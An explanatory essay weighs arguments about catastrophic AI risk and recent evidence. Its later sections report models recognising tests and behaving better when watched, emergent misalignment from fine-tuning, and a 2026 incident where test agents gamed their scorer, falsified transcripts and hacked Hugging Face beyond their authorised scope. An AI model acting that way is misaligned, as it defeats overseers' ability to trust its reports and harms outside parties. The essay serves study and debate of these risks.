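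Thorstad's objection is weaker against Christiano than against Yudkowsky. In the gradual scenario, no machine has to pursue power to the point of overthrowing humanity, because people have already given the power away. But Christiano's argument still requires many systems to have aims that conflict with human ones. Some of these systems might expose the others if their faults were small and varied, but they could all share the same fault if most were copies of a few models from a few companies.

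## Why safe behaviour in weaker systems is held not to settle the question

Companies test each AI model before they release it, millions of people use it, and the company retrains it when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think that however well this process reveals conflicts between present models' aims and human ones, it cannot show that a superintelligence would be safe.

### Before and after

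In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI at the point where a system, or several acting together, could kill everyone and stop people from changing the AI's goals. Earlier systems are too weak to do either. Developers have to do all their testing before that point, because nobody would be left to learn from a test that went badly after it. So whatever makes the systems safe must already be in place when they become that powerful, and it must work in conditions that nobody could test beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the fundamental difficulty that AI researchers face.

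Aircraft became safe as investigators found the causes of crashes and manufacturers changed the other aircraft. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Its developer might have corrected a thousand smaller faults by then, but would have had no practice with a failure of that kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem by imagining that you are thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the position. But Bob would know that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, and he would have no army to send against a parliament. If he behaved well, you would learn only how he behaves when he is weak and observed.

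Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of testing a weak AI by fooling it into thinking it could take over. They argue that a system stupid enough to fall for this is not the one people need to know about, and that hearing about a weapon is different from having built one. Researchers could also try to read a system's thoughts and predict what it would do with real power. This might succeed if they had a good theory of how such minds work, but they couldn't test the theory on a system that had that power, and the mind might change greatly as it became superintelligent or designed its successors. Having several superintelligences police one another does not help either, because that scheme would also have to work the first time.

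Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt. Designers of space probes can't test them at their destinations, but they have strong theories and understand their machines. Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment researchers have nothing comparable, and that even an excellent theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed many tests, and only small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, suggested that it would be wrong at speeds close to that of light. But this example supports their argument less than they want, because Newton's mechanics, though false, has worked for every journey anyone has made, including those to the Moon. The dispute is over how far a superintelligence lies outside the range that people can test.

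### "Could not" and "would not"

A system may be safe because it is unable to do great harm or because it would not do so even if it could, and its record would look the same in either case. A bank clerk who can approve payments of up to £100 may have gone ten years without stealing a million pounds, but nobody would cite this as proof of his honesty if he applied to be treasurer. The limit explains his record just as well, and it would no longer apply after the promotion.

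The agent in the off-switch example gains by resisting only if 0.7q > c, where q is the chance that resistance works and c is what the agent loses by trying. While q is close to zero, an agent that cares about people and one that doesn't will both let their owners switch them off. As agents become more capable, q rises, and the only ones that remain safe are those that would not resist even if they could.

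How much a test reveals depends on r, the probability that a system with bad aims would show them in it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has bad aims, and that a system with good aims always passes. Once the system has passed, the chance that its aims are bad is

0.2(1 − r) / (0.2(1 − r) + 0.8).

The chance falls to about 2% if r is 0.9, but only to about 19% if r is 0.05. Many tests can make up for a low r if each one gives a bad system an independent 5% chance of slipping up, since hardly any bad system would pass a thousand of them. But more tests add almost no evidence if a bad system passes every time for the same reason, that misbehaving would not benefit it yet. An optimist counts the conversations people have with chatbots every day as millions of separate tests, while Yudkowsky and Soares would count them as more or less the same test repeated.

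Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems unable to do harm than rely on them being unwilling to. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences against a misaligned system lie outside it, in secure computers, well-protected infrastructure and the checks that institutions already place on important decisions. The same defences work against misuse. They add that defenders can use AI too, and can examine the internal workings of a system they suspect. This is a real answer, because the harm a system can do depends on the world's defences as well as on its own abilities. Better defences would delay the point at which systems are no longer too weak to do harm.

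The AI Futures Project agrees that control of this kind is valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because it gives people time to find something better. It doubts that control would work on a superintelligence, and compares the problem to espionage. Ordinary computer security is good enough against ordinary criminals, but even with the best firewall, the CIA still has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies. Companies also deliberately remove limits on their models, such as by letting them spend money, run code or direct other models.

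### Whether lesser failures would give warning

The before-and-after argument assumes that some system will eventually be able to overpower people. For the first attempt to be decisive, the change in conditions must also be so sharp that methods that worked before stop working, and smaller failures must not give people a warning they can use.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see no reason to expect so sharp a change. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and open by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They argue that there are many levels of power between an agent that is powerless and one that could easily take over. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could just switch it off but it could not wipe out humanity. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation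 cleverer than the last, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but there would be many generations in which to notice and correct problems. Barnett and his co-founders think AI will also develop gradually enough to allow such corrections. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, they say, OpenAI's models became far more controllable because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

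In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break. He guesses they have in mind something like the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Without such a jump, each generation of AI could keep helping people align the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow growth would not help. They argue by analogy that if people tried to enslave dragons, the dragons would roast them once they matured, however long that took. Barnett and his colleagues respond that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

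Under the inequality, if c is 0.35, the agent complies when q is 0.49 and resists when q is 0.51. A slight increase in ability is enough to change its behaviour, so bad behaviour may not rise gradually even if ability does.

But the inequality also supports the critics. An agent for which c is just under 0.07 would resist as soon as q reached 0.1, and it would fail nine times out of ten. If systems differ in how much they stand to lose, those with less to lose will try earlier, and their failures will warn people about the more patient ones. A model that expects its makers to replace it within months also has a reason not to wait. Allowing many such attempts would be dangerous, since ten independent attempts at these odds would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Still, people would probably have a failed attempt to study before a successful one.

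If a company catches a model behaving badly and retrains it, the model might end up with better aims, or it might only become more careful about being caught. The company might not be able to tell which, because the bad behaviour would stop in both cases. The critics' example of GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that companies can correct faults they can see, but it is little evidence that they can correct faults a capable system has a reason to hide.

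People who take the danger seriously also disagree about warnings. Alexander wrote in his 2025 review of the book in Astral Codex Ten that most people in AI safety, including him, want to take modest steps for now, such as keeping companies honest and studying how models interpret commands. They expect to understand the threat better, and to have more public support, once truly frightening AI is close. People at MIRI don't count on a warning clear enough to bring that about and, according to Alexander, consider the modest steps far too weak for the danger.

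### Starting from the limit or from the machine

Some of this disagreement is about method. In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt (2022), a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, contrasts two ways of thinking about the risks of future systems. The "engineering" approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to grow. The "philosophy" approach starts from the limit, a very advanced system, and reasons back from there. It uses thought experiments that no current machine could act out, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, and it includes few details.

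Engineers and philosophers sometimes agree on a problem for different reasons. Both think misaligned objectives will cause more trouble as systems improve, but engineers believe this because of cases like Facebook's recommendation system, and philosophers because of arguments like Bostrom's. Both also worry about how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions. An engineer might worry about a self-driving car that encounters something new on the road. A philosopher might expect more data to fix the car, and worry instead about situations for which people could not provide data even in principle, such as the period after AI can overpower people.

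MIRI is close to the philosophical end. Its early researchers proved theorems about ideal agents, and its leaders still argue from what a superintelligence could do. The safety teams at AI companies are much closer to the engineering end because they have actual models to test and repair, although some of them also build artificial versions of failures that nobody has yet seen in real use. Christiano is somewhere in between. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and helped develop training on people's judgements of a model's behaviour, a method that companies later used for chatbots. But his account of people gradually handing over control concerned systems far beyond any that existed in 2021, and much of his later research looked for ways a training method might fail in the worst case.

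Steinhardt started out closer to the engineers and moved towards the middle. He noticed that machine-learning systems had repeatedly gained new kinds of abilities as they grew larger, and concluded that an engineer who took this record seriously would have to expect more such changes. Some important failures will then be absent from every existing system, and they may appear too quickly for people to wait for them before responding. Both points support Yudkowsky and Soares. He disagrees with the philosophers mainly because he thinks findings from carefully chosen experiments carry over to new systems surprisingly well. If he is right, the gap between before and after is real but much narrower than MIRI believes.

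### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and his colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares draw no testable predictions about present systems from their theory of how training works, which makes it "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because, they say, companies have trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and his colleagues reply that one could explain away anyone's good behaviour that way. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be absurd to suspect this without a particular reason.

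Barnett and his colleagues also object to the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. The book's supplement lists models that cheated at programming tasks, flattered their users or praised Hitler, and presents this as the behaviour to expect from machines with alien drives. They reply that people do these things too, so the list fits human drives better. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always found new developments compatible with their theory. The critics call this method closer to theology than to science.

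S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay point by point, says that no known model could survive without people or take over from them. A model that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing by it, so the fact that none has tried is weak evidence about what a stronger one would do. S.K. adds that human drives in a model would be little comfort, given what humans have done to one another.

The comparison with the biscuits is weaker than it looks. We trust the colleague partly because billions of people have had the chance to poison someone and very few have. We have no such record for AI systems that could get away with killing everyone. The theory can be falsified in principle, since building a superintelligence that left people unharmed would refute it, but that test could kill everyone if the theory were true. The critics are still right to want an earlier test, because anyone who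 claims to know how training shapes a mind should be able to predict something about the minds that companies are training now.

Their complaint also exposes a limit in the before-and-after argument. Even if no test can show that a superintelligence would be safe, it doesn't follow that it would be dangerous, just as the clerk's worthless record doesn't prove that he is a thief. The argument removes a reason for confidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares must base their prediction of disaster on other arguments, chiefly the comparison between training and evolution.

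Barnett and his colleagues think that comparison fails. Evolution can only alter genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every number in the network directly, which makes it more like the way a brain learns. We can predict fairly safely that a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will condemn it too. But some people in each generation reject what their neighbours taught them. The objection is a good reason to doubt the book's claim that an AI's aims will be "practically impossible to predict", but a weaker reason to think that the predictions will be accurate enough.

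### Three questions the book leaves open

Kraus accepts that the danger may be real, but he thinks the prediction depends on three things that nobody knows. The first is how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small mistakes have serious consequences. Kraus replies that other comparisons are more favourable. The predecessors of a superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants, while those of nuclear weapons were explosives. And evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could stop it, inspect the results and try a clever test. Kraus puts most hope in using AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that any AI able to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus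 thinks it is hard to rule out a system clever enough to have useful ideas that would still reliably avoid murdering people.

Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a plague. Kraus treats these steps as a list of things people could make harder, for example by guarding the AI's files better or by having cheap models read everything a powerful one writes. By the time a superintelligence existed, there might also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might try to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these agents to join forces and leave people out. That would require most of them to be misaligned as well, so the dispute again depends on the first question.

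Finally, Kraus asks what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system, which bears on whether people would get a useful warning. In the Sable scenario, the system can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically and no country has meaningful rules on AI. Kraus found this implausible, because lost jobs, scams and other disruptions would have alarmed the public by then. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that by July 2026 members of Congress had proposed one bill requiring companies to submit to audits and another requiring them to be able to shut their systems down quickly. The bills show that people had noticed the danger, but since they were only proposals, they do not show that people would deal with it.

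Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### The dispute over "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There are no past cases or precise models of AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more.

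Narayanan and Kapoor propose calling a risk "speculative" when the true risk might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, and more measurements resolved the question. When an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, however, most of the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet, so more measurements can't remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

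Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that organisations do not hand important decisions to untried machines. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, it would go straight back to its designers. A system must pass many such trials before anyone gives it real power. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will take orders too literally, but it doesn't address the fear that a machine will understand what its supervisors want and behave accordingly only until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on with the help of AI that detects it.

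The AI Futures Project makes two objections. The first is that there is no clear line between the two kinds of risk. Someone who knew the whole future would give nuclear war a probability of 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid, and people who don't know it disagree widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The project's forecasters concede that AI is the harder case, but think the difference is one of degree.

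Their second objection is that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if it were clear which risks are speculative. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from how fast it was spreading. "Base-raters" noted that very bad outcomes are rare and that the extrapolation rested on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project says that people who waited for proof were acting as though uncertainty meant safety.

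One success does not establish a rule, and Alexander acknowledges in his review that both heeding alarms and ignoring them can do harm. He lists falling sperm counts, dying bees and collapsing birth rates among the alarms that would change everything if they were true, and admits that he mostly ignores them. Ignoring such alarms has saved people from many useless upheavals. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions, and a more drastic response would have been far worse. But ignoring alarms also left governments unprepared for Covid. Alexander knows of no simple rule for deciding which alarms to heed. He thinks AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, and that people need to prevent an AI disaster because they could not react to it afterwards.

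Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to fund research on AI catastrophe, set up early warning systems and protect whistleblowers, which would be useful whoever turned out to be right. They oppose measures such as licences to build powerful models, which they think would concentrate power and restrict people's freedom for reasons that others can reasonably reject. They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The education writer Downes, who does not really agree with them, quotes their complaint that extraordinary measures "restrict activity based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones".

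This principle is sensible in most fields, but it cannot apply to a harm that would leave nobody to act on the demonstration. The before-and-after argument also weakens the comparison with YR4. An asteroid follows the same course whether or not astronomers are watching it, so each measurement brings them closer to the truth. A system that knew it was being observed might behave differently, which could make the observations misleading. Research could still settle the question, but only if researchers can distinguish a system that would not do harm from one that is not yet able to.

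### What would count against each side

Both sides can explain nearly anything after the event. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that a well-behaved model was too weak to do otherwise, and Narayanan and Kapoor can say that engineering works whenever developers repair a model that behaved badly. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, Alexander called it a textbook example of an AI pursuing success in ways that nobody intended. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed the company's neglect of basic engineering practice. She said that talk of autonomous machines let OpenAI avoid the blame. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be negligent with a system whose aims have also gone wrong.

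Predictions made in advance are stronger evidence. In 2025 the AI Futures Project argued that once companies trained models to carry out long tasks, the models would acquire goals based on succeeding at them, and Alexander counts the attack as a confirmation. Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions, about the limits of AI at forecasting and persuasion. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, claims that events have refuted these predictions or soon will. If so, AI may be harder to contain than Narayanan and Kapoor think, although this would not be evidence about its goals.

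Yudkowsky and Soares ought to become less worried if the same alignment methods kept working through several large increases in ability, especially in systems that had real opportunities to gain from misbehaving unobserved. They should also be impressed if researchers could look inside a model and repeatedly predict, correctly, how it would behave in conditions it had never encountered. They say the field lacks a theory of this kind. The last step would remain untested, but there would be much better reason to expect it to go well.

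The critics should worry if a safety method worked on every model up to a certain level of ability and then failed without any earlier decline, or if a model that behaved well for months in ordinary use turned out to have been waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. They should also worry if companies and governments understood a lesser disaster as a clear warning and carried on as before.

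## What experiments and incidents with current models have added

In August 2023 Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, and three colleagues proposed on LessWrong that AI safety researchers deliberately train "model organisms", AI models with a fault such as a habit of deceiving people. Researchers would then study where the fault came from and what removed it, much as biologists may breed mice with a human disease to study the disease. This let people who worried about future systems use existing ones to find out whether training can give a model a hidden aim, and whether more training gets rid of it.

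A fault that researchers create on purpose is good evidence that present methods can produce it, but poor evidence of how often those methods produce it by accident. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on AI systems that covertly work against the people in charge of them, recommends that researchers separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and collect more evidence of its tendencies. Much of that evidence came in 2026 from unplanned incidents.

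### Narrow training, broad effects

Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and received code with security holes and no warning. None of the examples concerned politics or medicine, yet the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight open-ended questions the researchers had selected, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

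Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Neither group showed the effect, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), so the security holes alone did not seem to explain it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a Chinese coding model.

Yudkowsky wrote on X that he would not have predicted this result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that training links many good things, including secure code, inside a model. If that is right, a little training in good behaviour might improve a model's behaviour in general.

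*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives some support for this. The researchers produced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the extra training and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on about 200 examples of good behaviour was enough to suppress the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code.

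The repair may be less complete than it looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. They also trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and found that a reminder of programming could still bring the misalignment back. Even training on insecure code meant for teaching, which had seemed harmless in 2025, led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers when the questions resembled the training examples.

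Another of their models was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It behaved well when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when he said he was bored on a fishing trip. A model can therefore pass many safety tests that lack the cue and still fail elsewhere, without any plan to deceive the testers.

These experiments have important limits. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial. Wang and colleagues used mostly synthetic bad advice, and when they used human-written text instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the training had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly malicious, but it deceived and sabotaged oversight more often.

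Researchers also disagree about why emergent misalignment occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) observes that each explanation rests on a different combination of models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations, so there may be more than one effect to explain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards. This is a modest example of the advance prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares say the field cannot yet make.

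### Tests that a model can recognise

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment in preventing "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. They trained models to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test not used in training.

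However, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and in one training run the share of cases where they did so rose from 2% to 20.6%. Models behaved better when their reasoning contained such remarks than when it did not, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

A rough calculation shows how much recognising tests could lower measured misbehaviour. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 7.9%, even though it behaves the same as before in situations it doesn't recognise as tests. An increase of this size could not produce a thirtyfold fall by itself, so the training probably did some good. But a model might also recognise tests without mentioning it, and nobody knows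 how often that happens.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. It argues that many scheming studies share this weakness and often lack hypotheses and control groups. It does not claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. The criticism applies less to research on emergent misalignment, which used control groups from the start. *Scheming in the wild* adds that some experiments encourage bad behaviour, for example by prompting a model to play an evil AI.

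### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved in a way nobody had asked for while OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its commercial products to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

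About 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

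Impossible tasks seem to have prompted many of them. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct codes without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each code. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face partly to find out how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their codes.

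The two reports differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues studied the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that about 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer and about 30% mainly for solutions or other agents' records. They used AI systems to classify the agents and did not have time to check the results closely. The difference matters because an agent that steals solutions has taken a shortcut on its task, while one that learns how to fool the scorer may be able to use that knowledge on later tasks too. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a good score and showed no sign of intending to harm Hugging Face.

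Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, including one that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part, and another decided against interfering with Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. These agents took part even though they could explain what was wrong with the attack, whereas Thorstad had taken some comfort from GPT-4o's ability to explain why it would not do something terrible.

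Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit the usual picture of a machine that protects itself and its goal. Agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. One hesitated because it still had a large budget for its task, but decided that it had almost no chance of succeeding anyway. An agent that expects to fail gives up little by volunteering. Other agents had something to lose, and often wrote about helping their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work together when they were given a tool for it, and thinks this habit spread to situations where they had no such tool.

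### How far to trust the accounts

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they were asked to look only at 7–13 July, but the investigators give 26 June as the official start and say nearly all their data came from July. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One reader, commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that officials get after an air crash.

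The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. These were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes that they had missed.

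The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted an attacker's point of view uncritically, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. It also made other errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They say they could not have completed an investigation of this size in the time they had without it.

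Kraus hopes that AI can help to solve alignment. In August 2026 Anthropic published work on automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that carry out alignment research. This suggests that the problem is more tractable, since companies could do more safety research by running more agents. Automated research works best where people or an automatic test can tell a good result from a bad one. The Hugging Face investigation had no answer key, and experienced researchers had trouble checking more than a thousand pages of analysis.

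### Poor security or bad aims

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents taking the same hacking test. Staff saw that the agents had improvised a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July they found that agents had taken control of a shared service. They rebuilt it, closed the security holes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a new way to communicate.

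Training had also rewarded the cheating. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate software it could test but not see. It got hold of the hidden original, handed in a copy and was rewarded. Another agent had to make a social media post show a certain time, which the site did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems had both become more common as training continued.

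A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that these facts are enough to explain the attack. Training had rewarded the tactics, many of which human hackers have used for decades. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, and put them in a badly secured environment. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

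The essay's explanation is much closer to the rationalists' than its tone suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that training rewards whatever works, which may not be what the designers intended, and they don't claim that a machine needs volition in any deeper sense. The essay calls misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions by hacking a website. Calling the first case misuse and the second misalignment removes most of the problem, though it leaves open whose intentions count.

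The two sides disagree mainly about what the attack implies for later systems. The sceptics' best evidence is that when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A rationalist would reply that the instructions restrained the models' behaviour without necessarily changing their aims, and that companies run their newest models internally, often with fewer safeguards, before they sell them. Better security is worth having on either view, but if the agents' aims were also wrong, it has to keep improving as the agents become more capable.

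Rationalists focus on the combination of an unintended aim with growing ability. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives a more alarmed account than the official report she co-wrote. She points out that the typical cheating incident known to the public six months earlier involved a single agent that altered a test or opened an answer file. By July, hundreds of agents were researching general methods of cheating together. She felt that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That fraction is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the rest would involve, and several of the agents' biggest projects failed. One commenter asked why OpenAI had not simply used computers with no internet connection.

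Other people point to AI companies' own risk assessments. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic judged that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. This is useful evidence about that model because Anthropic could examine it closely, but the company also had a commercial interest in the answer. Yudkowsky could accept the assessment, because he expects models to be safe while they are weak. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't contradict it, since the attack harmed a real company but came nowhere near a catastrophe.

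In late September, Singal reported in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is evidence that a company can notice this kind of fault before release and give up revenue because of it. It is also evidence that OpenAI had not solved the problem two months after the attack, despite having strong reasons to try.

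### What people had predicted

If you think the rationalist and sceptical views are equally likely to be true, and that an attack like this was 60% likely if the rationalist view is true and 30% likely if the sceptical one is, the attack should raise your confidence in the rationalist view from 50% to 67%. If you think bad security made the attack equally likely on both views, your confidence should stay at 50%. People who choose these numbers after the attack can easily pick ones that favour their own view, so predictions made before July deserve more weight.

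The clearest success is the prediction that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the example in 2016 of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of cleaning it up, and agents that falsify records to satisfy a scorer do much the same thing. Observed behaviour also fits Omohundro's example of a chess robot that breaks into computers because they would help it win. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a general interest in acquiring credentials or infrastructure. But neither prediction included a date or an estimate of how often the behaviour would occur, and sceptics who had followed the research could also have made the prediction about rewards.

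The AI Futures Project made a more specific forecast in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which described a model that might be able to hack into servers and spread copies of itself by January 2027. The attack supports the forecast about hacking and came a few months before the scenario's date. It is weaker support for the fear that such a model would try to survive, because these agents focused on their scores and some gave up their own runs.

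The agents in the attack left tens of thousands of messages and wrote out their plans in readable language, unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's 2022 story, which gives no sign of its intentions until it strikes. He was describing a far more capable system, so the attack doesn't refute him, but it doesn't support his story either. Singal calls the attack a low-stakes example of the paperclip argument. He is right that it required no malice, but the argument's single-minded pursuit of one goal fits less well, since agents often neglected their own tasks to help others.

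Narayanan and Kapoor had expected unreliable systems to fail their trials and be sent back to their designers. OpenAI eventually shut down the research model and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the research model caused the damage during a trial, after staff had seen an earlier version of the same behaviour and let the tests continue.

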